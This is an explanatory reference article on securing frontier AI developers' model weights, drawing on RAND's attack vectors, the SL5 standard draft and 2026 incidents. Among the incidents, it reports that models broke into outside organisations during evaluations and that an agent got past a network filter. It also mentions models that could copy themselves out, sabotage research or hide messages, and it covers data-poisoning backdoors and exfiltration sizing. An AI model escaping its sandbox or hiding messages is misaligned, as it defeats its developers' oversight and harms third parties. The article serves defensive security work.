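# Moving from conventional cybersecurity into protecting frontier AI developers

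## What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models are expensive to make, and rivals, criminals and foreign governments would like to have them. A finished model is a set of computer files, which anyone who gains access to them can copy. Most people with the skills to protect those files, and the work that goes into them, learned security elsewhere, such as on cloud platforms, in chip companies, corporate IT departments and banks, or in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. How much of their experience applies depends on what an AI developer has to protect and from whom.

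### One model from data to deployment

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of asset: the models themselves, the research and software that would help a rival build something comparable, the inputs an attacker could poison, and the outputs an attacker could learn from. These assets arise at different stages of a model's life. For each one, the draft calls for confidentiality (no outsider reads it), integrity (no one tampers with it) and availability (no one takes it away). It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works out security requirements with engineers from AI companies and data centres.

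A language model is trained on enormous quantities of text, computer code and images. Developers often scrape this data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they have little exclusive control over it, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Tampering is the larger worry. An attacker who plants material in the data, which is called poisoning, can try to give the finished model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen phrase triggers it.

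Training comes next. At this point the model is a fixed arrangement of simple arithmetic operations, called its architecture, with billions of adjustable numbers in it. A training cluster, which is thousands of specialised chips (accelerators) on a fast internal network, runs the data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. It repeats this for weeks or months. The final numbers are the model's weights. A thief at this stage might want the training method more than the weights. A saboteur might make small changes to the code or the data, which could leave the developer with a worse model and no idea why.

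During the training run, the cluster saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not wipe out all the progress. Each checkpoint is another copy that an attacker could steal. Copies also end up outside the cluster. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

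Before release, staff test the model and make variants of it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an undated essay that mentions events as late as spring 2026, lists several that are kept internal: "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, versions trained to deceive or cheat so that researchers can study the behaviour, and versions with extra training in dangerous subjects to find out how bad misuse could get. Any of these could do more harm in the wrong hands than the public product. The model under test may also be a danger itself, since a capable model with access to internal systems could try to copy itself to outside computers or sabotage research. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct form of insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

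Once a model is released, it runs to answer requests, which is called inference. Customers usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The weights are now in use all day on systems that can be reached from the internet. Customers can misuse the model, and competitors can train a cheaper one on its answers, a technique called distillation. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse China-based companies of distilling American models. Intruders may also use a model they have no right to access. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor,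 on the day the model's restricted release began.

### Why a thief would want the weights

A model's weights are the billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent its knowledge, according to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone who has the weights and the matching software can run the model.

RAND focused its study on weights because they hold the results of everything expensive about developing a model. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), so GPT-4's training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are from 2024, but the large gap between training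 and running costs matters more than the exact amounts. A thief still needs accelerators to run the model on, some knowledge of its architecture and a few competent engineers. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND work, called such requirements "fairly small potatoes".

Theft also removes the developer's control over how a model is used. A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor what customers do. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A developer can't ban someone who is running a stolen copy, and that person can remove the refusals with a modest amount of further training. The same is true of open-weight models, which anyone can download.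 RAND notes that once a developer has published the weights, there is no point in guarding any particular copy.

One objection to guarding model weights is that a stolen model becomes outdated as soon as the next generation appears. Nevo accepts this when the thief wants economic advantage, though even then the theft might save years. The objection is weaker when the fear is catastrophe, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out. Another objection is that open-weight models are catching up, so a thief could soon download much of what they would otherwise steal. The Chinese company Moonshot claims frontier-level performance in some categories for its open Kimi K3, but concedes that it trails the best American models overall. Thiergart replies that near-parity changes the motive, because closely matched rivals have more reason to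 sabotage each other, especially once AI systems do much of the research that produces the next models. That argument is plausible, but it is a better reason to protect the integrity of training runs than the secrecy of weights.

An AI developer has to protect the techniques and know-how behind its models as well as the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to cover them. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. A stolen technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, though it isn't a working model and is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Techniques are also harder to track than weights, which are stored on disks where a defender can count the copies, because some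 of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

### Five categories of attacker and five security levels

A defence that stops an amateur hacker will not stop a foreign intelligence service, and no company can afford to treat every intruder as an intelligence service. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC) and defined a security level (SL) to match each. The categories grade the operation rather than the group behind it, so a low-effort attempt by a skilled group ranks near the bottom.

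| Category | Comparable effort | Budget up to | Plain example | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some training, several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist trying a downloaded hacking tool on random addresses | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for any firm with an out-of-date server | SL2 |
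| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | A ransomware gang, or an employee with a grudge | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine assignment | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | A major power's campaign against a rival's nuclear programme | SL5 |

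Insiders fit this scale badly. They have little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but they already have access. RAND grouped them with the crime syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. The Indian Express, in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, reports that US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. If the charge is true, the engineer needed only an employee's ordinary access. Nevo imagines a chief executive who is 98% sure that each of the 50 employees who can read the weights will stay honest. The chance that all 50 do is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a leak. This calculation assumes that the employees decide independently and that somebody tempts or pressures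 them, so it supports keeping access lists short but does not predict how likely a leak is.

Nevo cites the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russian foreign intelligence, to show the scale of what states can do. The attackers corrupted the update mechanism of a widely used software product to place a backdoor in 18,000 organisations. They then picked more than 200 for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. The operation went unnoticed for about 14 months.

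The security levels are cumulative, and one measure from each gives an idea of the climb:

- **SL1:** staff log in with a second proof of identity besides the password.
- **SL2:** weights stay on servers and never on a local device.
- **SL3:** even authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.
- **SL4:** hardware caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.
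- **SL5:** except where a model is serving users, its weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world.

The definitions are worded less confidently at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas one could only "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system stops most top-priority state operations. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and the SL5 Task Force hopes to make it available to developers by 2028 or 2029. The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but split on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed targets. RAND says its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

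### Where developers stand

No public audit places any developer on this scale. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in her May 2025 talk that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few very advanced ones were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. A year or so later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4. Anthropic, for instance, allows only approved programs to run and limits outgoing data, though it enforces that limit in the network, whereas SL4 would require enforcing it in hardware.

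Together, the two estimates suggest progress of about half a level to a level in a year, but they come from different people, and neither is based on published measurements. The incidents of 2026 are another reason for caution about the newer estimate. Under SL3, suppliers' security should match the developer's own, and the April intrusion at Anthropic came through a contractor. At OpenAI, five people told The Indian Express that staff had warned for years about lax controls. The company replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and one source said that it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. Even a solid SL3 would not be a defence against states, the adversary that most worries the people who write about this.

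### Four jobs called "AI security"

Job titles and course names use "AI security" for at least four kinds of work.

Protecting AI developers means preventing unauthorized access to their weights, research and training systems.

Any hospital, retailer or ministry that connects an AI model to its own systems has to secure its use of that model. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and recorded more than 127,000 outside requests. One visitor sent full instructions for using the supposed model to scan for new targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners. The owner of a real service hijacked this way would lose computing time and perhaps passwords, but the attacker would not have stolen a frontier model.

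Misuse testers check what a model will do for someone with bad intentions. The instructions that Symantec captured included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. This one cast the model as a fictional companion devoted to the operator. Testers try such jailbreaks before criminals do, and their findings concern how the model behaves, regardless of who holds its files.

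AI for cyber defence uses the model as a tool to protect software, which may have nothing to do with AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, cites a 2024 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which an AI agent found and patched a flaw in the widely used database software SQLite without human help.

### Where the defenders come from

People who move into protecting AI developers tend to come from one of five backgrounds. Cloud security engineers keep the customers of a shared computing platform apart and control who may start, change or reach its machines. Hardware security engineers design and test chips and firmware so that a device runs only approved code and protects the secrets stored on it, even from someone with physical access. Enterprise security teams protect a company's laptops, accounts, email and network, and respond to break-ins.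 Security teams at banks and payment firms do much the same under regulatory supervision, and also detect fraud and enforce rules that prevent any single employee from moving large sums alone. Defence and intelligence staff protect classified information from foreign intelligence services by vetting people, isolating networks and guarding buildings.

RAND includes this kind of mixture in its benchmarks. At SL3 the security team should draw on varied experience from leading organisations, and at SL4 it needs people who have dealt with intelligence agencies. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank contributors including a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, a former security chief of Google Cloud and the current security chief of OpenAI.

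## How much of protecting model weights is conventional security

Most of the work of protecting model weights is conventional security, judging by the kinds of attack a developer has to stop. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways of getting at a model's weights. Thirty are attacks that banks, ministries and software firms already face. Five are familiar attacks aimed at equipment, software or files particular to AI development, and three exist only because the target is an AI model. These categories are this reference's own, and someone who defined them differently could count as few as two or as many as eight attacks in the last one.

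However, "conventional" covers a wide range of skills. Fourteen of the thirty are closer to espionage or burglary than to ordinary IT security, so a former intelligence officer would recognise them but a cloud engineer may never have dealt with one.

### How RAND compiled its list

The 38 items are attack vectors, meaning steps that bring an attacker closer to reaching, opening or taking the weights. A real theft would usually combine several.

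RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government specialists in national security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The researchers also read academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage.

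An attack suggested by an interviewee or a document went on the list if a search found a case in which someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public. Several of the AI-specific attacks were listed because experts thought them new but likely.

Experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each of the five attacker categories. Each score represented the rough chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. The researchers showed the experts draft scores, collected objections and held in-person workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the final scores are rounded estimates of the experts' central view.

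The scores helped determine which defences belong at which security level. If a vector scores above 1 for crime syndicates but only 1 for weaker attackers, the defence against it first appears at SL3. Eight vectors score 1 for every attacker weaker than a state intelligence agency, so a company that worries only about criminals could ignore them.

The experts largely agreed about digital break-ins but disagreed widely about physical attacks, human spies and compromised suppliers. Most agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

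### Sorting the 38 attack vectors

In the table below, an attack is classed as "familiar method, unfamiliar setting" if RAND's description links a well-known technique to something that AI developers have and most organisations lack. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about or has not dealt with.

| RAND's category | Conventional | Familiar method, unfamiliar setting | Specific to AI |
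|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4: flaws with a patch available; reported flaws without a full patch; individual zero-days; zero-days in bulk | 0 | 0 |
| Compromising credentials | 4: tricking staff; cracking passwords; finding exposed credentials; widening access from a first foothold | 0 | 0 |
| Undermining access control | 4: weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; bugs in the access software; stolen secrets that a whole protocol relies on | 0 | 0 |
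| Bypassing the main defences | 2: wrong settings; weaker alternative logins | 1: less secure copies of the data | 0 |
| AI-specific attacks | 0 | 2: flaws in machine-learning software and hardware; tampering with the machine-learning supply chain | 3: prompts that make a model run code; model extraction; model distillation |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 2: crossing into isolated networks; eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1: side-channel attacks | 0 |
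| Physical access | 7: reaching the machines; planting devices such as USB sticks; devices in homes or hotels; defeating locks and cameras; opening protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover | 0 | 0 |
| Supply chain | 2: outside code in the company's own software; vendors with access to information | 1: services and equipment the company uses | 0 |
| Human intelligence | 5: bribes and persuasion; extortion; planted job candidates; leverage over the organisation; access its leaders approve | 0 | 0 |
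| **Total** | **30** | **5** | **3** |

The five in the middle column require some new learning, mostly about where to look. One of them is extra copies of sensitive data. RAND's examples include a stolen laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had records on 17.5 million people. At an AI developer, a forgotten copy might be a checkpoint left over from a training run. Someone who has hunted for stray database backups already understands the problem and only has to learn where training runs leave files.

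Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's electricity use, heat, noise or radio signals, are decades old. RAND warns that AI accelerators may be easier targets than older chips because they are newer. Many experts thought the weights were too large to leak this way, so the more likely target is a short encryption key that decrypts them. The entry for services and equipment is in the middle column because the equipment includes accelerators, though it also includes printers and air conditioning.

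RAND labels the two machine-learning entries in the middle column as AI-specific, though it also describes one as a subset of running unauthorised code and the other as a variation on supply chain attacks. Both may require more knowledge of machine learning than the ordinary versions but less skill at finding flaws, because machine-learning software is often poorly secured.

Conventional security experience helps less with the three remaining attacks. If a model can run code, a prompt can sometimes get it to run the attacker's code. Model extraction works out a model's parameters from its answers, and distillation uses those answers to train another model to imitate it. The experts' views on the feasibility of extraction ranged from "very easy to obviously infeasible".

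The borderline cases move the total as follows:

- On RAND's own labels, five vectors are specific to AI, or 13% of the list.
- If prompts that trigger code count as a new form of the old trick of smuggling commands into a program's input, only extraction and distillation remain, or 5%.
- If everything that requires some knowledge of machine learning counts, the figure is eight, or 21%.

Even extraction has a loose precedent in conventional security. RAND points out that attackers could repeatedly query an early mobile-phone authentication algorithm to recover its secret key, which its designers had meant to prevent.

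These percentages don't measure how much of a security team's time goes to AI-specific work, because RAND counts military takeover as one item and all of social engineering, one of the most common ways into any company, as another. The rule that favoured attacks with a record of success also favoured older attacks. More importantly, the list covers only the theft of weights. RAND left out poisoned training data and most ways of manipulating a model through its inputs, which are AI-specific threats to a model's integrity. A list of everything that can go wrong at an AI developer would have a larger AI-specific share, perhaps much larger.

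### What the recommended measures add

RAND's recommended measures do not become more specific to AI as the attackers become stronger. If they did, conventional experience would run out where developers most need help. The table counts the measures that each level adds to the one below, taking each entry in RAND's overview tables as one measure. The AI-specific column follows RAND's heading "AI model resilience". The other two columns are again this reference's sorting.

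| Level | New measures | Conventional | Familiar but built around the model | AI-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 40 | 34 | 4 | 2 |
| SL4 | 41 | 35 | 4 | 2 |
| SL5 | 17 | 16 | 0 | 1 |

The AI-specific share stays at about one in twenty across the levels. At SL3, a developer has to detect inputs crafted to mislead the model and limit how many queries one set of credentials can make. At SL4, it also has to screen the model's outputs and reconstruct them before release. SL5 adds only one AI-specific measure, which is to make every response take the same time so that attackers can't learn anything from the timing. The measures built around the model include software interfaces that make weights hard to copy (SL3) and confidential computing (SL4), which protects data while a chip is using it.

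The defence gets deeper with each level. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND also borrows from existing rules. An SL3 developer should meet SP 800-171, an American standard for contractors that hold sensitive government information. The SL4 benchmark includes FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified federal data, and the SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to that of Top Secret compartmented intelligence.

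The count probably understates the AI-specific work in two ways. RAND omitted AI-specific defences that had little evidence behind them, so this young field may eventually need more entries. The tables also leave out some hard problems. RAND says that serving a model to customers at SL5 requires more research, and it recommends developing a new kind of device for this, which security teams cannot yet buy. The device would be modelled on the sealed modules that banks use to guard encryption keys, but specialised for machine learning.

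### Standards that start from an existing catalogue

Two groups have tried to write security standards for AI as overlays, which are documents that add to or change a standard catalogue of security controls for a particular setting. Both started from SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control in it is a general instruction, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in.

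The SL5 standard is the more ambitious attempt. Members of the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025, wrote it. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, the institute runs the task force as a project with about 50 participants from AI companies, chip makers, data-centre operators and government. By March 2026 its technical track alone had 100 people. The aim is to let a developer switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to.

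Thiergart and colleagues chose SP 800-53 because high-security organisations already use it and could therefore adopt the new standard more easily, and because an overlay shows readers only what is new. The version updated in June 2026 has 43 controls across 10 families, the catalogue's term for groups such as access control and personnel security. Each entry contains the NIST text with some of the blanks filled in, plus guidance for SL5. The controls belong to a five-part architecture covering networks, buildings, machines, staff and suppliers.

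One NIST control, for example, requires organisations to prevent information from leaving a system without permission and to test that they can. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware-enforced cap on how much data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. The cap should make stealing the weights impractically slow even if nobody notices the attempt. A network engineer knows how to limit traffic, but setting this cap also requires knowing how large the model is and how much output its users need, because the method works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate traffic.

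At least 14 of the 43 controls have substantial AI content. Eleven deal wholly or partly with accelerators, and mostly require protections that other secure hardware already has. Another three require the developer to screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt or deceive a model. At the other extreme, ten controls on purchasing and suppliers consist mainly of instructions to follow NIST's existing guide to supply chain risk. Much of the rest covers vetting staff, controlling entry to buildings and encrypting links between sites.

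The AI-specific share, a third, is higher than in RAND's list, as one would expect from a draft that leaves out what organisations should already be doing. The draft also covers only measures that take years to prepare. According to the draft, a developer will need most controls from existing high-security baselines as well. Adding those would lower the AI-specific share.

Because these requirements could fit into an existing catalogue, much practical knowledge carries over. People who have worked with SP 800-53 know its vocabulary, how to assign responsibility for a control and how to collect evidence that someone has carried it out. But they may not know how to meet every requirement, because SP 800-53 controls are so general that almost any security problem fits under one of them. For example, the control on screening data for "unsanctioned information" now covers attempts to poison a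 model's training. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available methods cannot reliably detect such attempts by a sophisticated attacker, so they require developers to hold incoming data in a separate area and to fund research.

Controls that sound familiar may also be unsuited to AI work. The SL5 draft requires each enclave that holds weights to sit in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. These rules would be ordinary for a classified archive, but an AI developer might want to train one model across several sites, which requires exchanging large amounts of data continually. The draft acknowledges that its rules could make such training infeasible and lists this as an open question. Answering it takes someone who understands both the threat and the training process.

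NIST's own overlays provide less evidence so far. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes NIST's project, which was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026. NIST renamed it to comply with an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans overlays for five uses, four for organisations that use or adapt AI models and agents and one for AI developers. When the name changed, the project page had a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline of the overlay for predictive models, but no finished overlays.

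In its outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the standard set of SP 800-53 controls for systems of moderate importance, and asks for comments on that assumption. Elsewhere NIST says that the security of an AI system is closely tied to that of the IT infrastructure it runs on, and that the overlays are voluntary. NIST therefore treats AI security as an addition to ordinary security. Until it publishes the overlay for developers, nobody can say how much it thinks they need to add.

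NIST is also drafting a broader guide, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Megas and colleagues say the profile is not meant to replace existing frameworks. It is intended for organisations of every kind, most of which will never train a frontier model, so it contains little about how well conventional security serves the few that do.

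### The failures of 2026

Security failures at AI developers offer another test, since they show what has gone wrong in practice. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes three at Anthropic in spring 2026. In March, a misconfigured content management system made information about the Mythos Preview model public before the company intended. Later that month, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The third was the April intrusion through a contractor.

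These look like ordinary lapses. Wrong settings and vendors with too much access are both on RAND's conventional list, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone needed machine learning knowledge to cause, exploit or prevent them. Only the April case involved access to a model, and the reports describe people using it without permission rather than taking its files.

Two later disclosures are harder to classify. Anthropic said on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). OpenAI said it stopped a training run after an AI agent got past a filter on its network access and queried an outside chatbot on 20 September (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after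 agent bypasses internet curbs*).

In both cases the defences had a familiar weakness. Network engineers have long known that test systems should have no route to live ones and that a single filter is a weak barrier. The unfamiliar part was the model. Ordinary software under test does not look for a way out, but the model could find and attack targets by itself, so an open connection that might have gone unnoticed for years led to a break-in. An engineer would have underestimated the danger by thinking of the model as a program to be tested rather than as something closer to a skilled and unpredictable contractor.

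RAND's 38 vectors describe how people steal weights, so they don't cover a model that misbehaves. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against a misbehaving model overlap substantially with defences against a hostile state, which is plausible for isolation and limits on outgoing data. The overlap is probably weaker for monitoring, because a programme that watches for disgruntled staff would miss much of what a misbehaving model could do. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a guide from a career-advice non-profit, warns that an AI system might have broader access than any single employee, act faster than people can intervene, and hide messages in text that looks harmless.

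Five incidents at two companies are too few to support a percentage, and they are only the ones that became public. RAND's interviewees said that the great majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public, so published incidents will overstate how common basic mistakes are relative to successful spying. The incidents do show that leading developers still make basic mistakes, which is a reason to hire people who are good at basic security.

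### Is the AI part easy to learn?

80,000 Hours concludes from the resemblance to conventional work that experienced security professionals can apply for jobs immediately. It says most people will find it much easier to pick up the relevant knowledge of AI than to acquire security skills. It argues that the AI knowledge is mostly conceptual and that they can teach it to themselves or learn it on the job, while learning to look at a system as an attacker would takes time and practice.

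The guide also covers restraining misaligned AI systems and checking that countries keep to agreements on AI, so the claim includes some work that is much further from ordinary security than preventing weight theft is. 80,000 Hours has an interest in the answer because it wants more people to enter the field, and it offers no data on how long newcomers take to become useful. It does qualify the claim by saying that the speed of AI progress and the technology's unusual properties call for new approaches.

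Others emphasise that common security standards were not designed for AI training. Thiergart and colleagues call some of the SL5 requirements "significant departures from current day standard practice". For example, the requirements would ban interactive coding environments, in which researchers try out code a few lines at a time, from the enclaves that hold weights. All code would have to pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it could run there. This would slow down research, which people writing a standard for a bank's payment system have no reason to consider.

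The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because 80,000 Hours is discussing how fast people can learn, while the complaint about standards is about whether the standards cover the job. An engineer who can find the weak points of an unfamiliar system may do well at an AI developer even though no checklist fits the work. Someone whose main skill is applying a checklist will find the move much harder.

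Up to about SL3, the evidence favours 80,000 Hours' view. The attacks are mostly well known, experts broadly agree on the defences, and a competent team from another industry would recognise the lapses reported at Anthropic in the spring. At SL4 and SL5 the obstacles are greater, and many are new to nearly everyone. A machine-learning researcher has no more experience than a bank's security chief of keeping out a foreign intelligence service while thousands of accelerators exchange data. For those levels, 80,000 Hours is probably right about which half of the job is quicker to learn, but readers would be too optimistic if they concluded that the rest is already known.

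## The machine-learning knowledge needed to handle weights

A security engineer can design most of the controls on a model's weights without knowing how to train a model. But they need to know what the files contain, how many copies a research group makes and what people want to do with them. Above all, they need to know how small a useful copy can be, because a limit on outgoing data fails if it is based on the wrong size.

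### A checkpoint's life

Developers commonly store each model parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights of a model with one trillion parameters occupy 2 terabytes (TB). No single accelerator can hold that much. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes (GB) of memory, the weights alone need eleven accelerators, and training needs many more because they also have to hold intermediate results.

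Engineers split the model across chips. They may put different layers on different chips, or cut the large grids of numbers inside a layer into slices and give each chip a slice. When the cluster saves a checkpoint, each machine usually writes its own part, producing a directory of many files with an index of which piece goes where. A single piece is of little use to a thief, but a monitoring rule that looks for one enormous file leaving storage will miss someone who takes the pieces one at a time. Ordinary restarts can also cause false alarms. If a run resumes on a different number of chips, the software reads the entire checkpoint and splits it again, which looks a lot like theft in an access log.

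A training checkpoint is also much larger than the model. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, keeps running averages for each one, and the training software often keeps a more precise copy of each parameter as well. In a common set-up this comes to 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working weight, 4 for the precise copy and 8 for two running averages. The trillion-parameter model has a 14 TB checkpoint. The developer needs all of it to resume training, but a thief who only wants to run the model needs at most the 2 TB of working weights.

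How often a cluster should save depends on how often it breaks down, because saving too rarely loses work in each crash and saving too often takes time away from training. A standard approximation puts the best interval at √(2*cM*), where *c* is the time a save takes and *M* is the average time between failures. With a one-minute save and a failure every three hours, that is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. These inputs are only illustrative, and real clusters can do part of the saving in the background. At that rate, the run would write about 76 checkpoints a day, totaling more than 1,000 TB. Developers delete most checkpoints and keep a few to study or return to, so the deletion rule is a security control even if they wrote it to save disk space.

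### Counting the copies

RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public API, and deployments that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each needs at least one copy of the model, and there will be backups too.

Researchers then make variants. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, produces another full-sized model unless the researcher uses a method that saves only the changes. Those changes can fit in a small file that is useless without the original model, though it may be the sensitive part if it removes the model's refusals. Evaluation teams keep a frozen version so that their results stay comparable. Engineers who prepare the model for customers convert it into formats that run faster. To serve many people at once, the developer runs many replicas, each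 of which holds the full weights in accelerator memory, even if the storage system holds only one copy.

Security teams often search for stray files by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. This finds exact duplicates of model weights but misses copies that have been fine-tuned, converted or re-split, because changing a single bit changes the hash, so someone also has to keep a record of which model came from which.

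RAND's SL2 benchmark accounts for untracked copies that researchers may have made, for instance by moving weights to a separate server to work on them. The developer must either prevent copies that break its rules or search for them regularly. At SL3, employees can no longer make an extra copy themselves. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each deliberate copy of the full weights.

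People requesting access tend to say they need the model, but they need different things from it. An evaluator usually needs only its answers. Someone fine-tuning it has to change the weights but rarely has to look at them. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, need the values inside it as it runs and sometimes the weights themselves. Infrastructure engineers need administrator rights on the machines, which may let them read the weights even though their job never requires it. A newcomer who can tell these cases apart can turn down most requests for the weight files and still give people what they need.

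### Why encryption does not cover a running model

Encrypting the stored weight files is routine, and RAND expects it from SL1 onwards, but it doesn't protect the weights while the model runs. To produce an answer, the chips turn the user's text into numbers, then repeatedly multiply those numbers by the weights and add up the results. They need the unencrypted values to do this. Cryptographers have ways to calculate with encrypted numbers, but these are far too slow for a frontier model. Thiergart and colleagues accept that sensitive data has to be unencrypted during computation, so they want tamper protection around the accelerators' processing cores and memory.

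While a model is serving customers, all its weights are held decrypted in memory, so an intruder who controls the host machine may be able to read them even if they are encrypted on disk. Encrypted databases have a milder version of this problem, because they must decrypt records before anyone can use them but can decrypt a few at a time. Confidential computing can reduce the risk to weights if the hardware supports it.

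### How long a theft takes

The weights' size makes them harder to work with, but also slower to steal. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which would take about 44 hours to transfer out at 100 megabits per second (Mb/s), roughly the speed of a good home connection, and about 185 days at 1 Mb/s. A 10-megabyte customer list would take only 80 seconds at 1 Mb/s, so companies guarding ordinary data rarely rely on limiting outbound bandwidth.

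However, the thief doesn't need all 16 bits, because quantisation can store each parameter less precisely. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small groups, stores one scaling factor per group, and rounds each parameter to the nearest of 16 steps. The model loses some accuracy, but RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently. The file shrinks to about 500 GB, plus a little for the scaling factors, and the transfer times fall to a quarter. Lossless compression, the kind used in zip files, saves much less, so an engineer who tests a transfer limit by zipping the weights will overestimate how well it protects them.

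RAND suggests a still larger safety margin, which assumes that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the network process any given piece of text, so a thief who took a quarter of the weights might still obtain dangerous abilities. The last column below uses one of RAND's example limits, 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour.

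| What leaves | Size | At 100 Mb/s | At 1 Mb/s | At 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | 14 TB | 13 days | 3.5 years | 4,000 years |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days | 570 years |
| Weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 11 hours | 46 days | 143 years |
| A tenth of the 16-bit size | 200 GB | 4.4 hours | 19 days | 57 years |

An engineer who has never heard of quantisation and wants a theft to take at least a year might see 14 TB in the checkpoint directory and limit outbound traffic to about 3.5 Mb/s. At that rate, a 4-bit copy could be stolen in 13 days. A colleague who knows to ignore the optimiser's data would start from 2 TB and choose about 0.5 Mb/s, which would still let the 4-bit copy be stolen in three months. Someone who followed RAND's advice would start from 200 GB and, using the same calculation, arrive at roughly 0.05 Mb/s, about 70 times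 stricter than the first engineer's limit.

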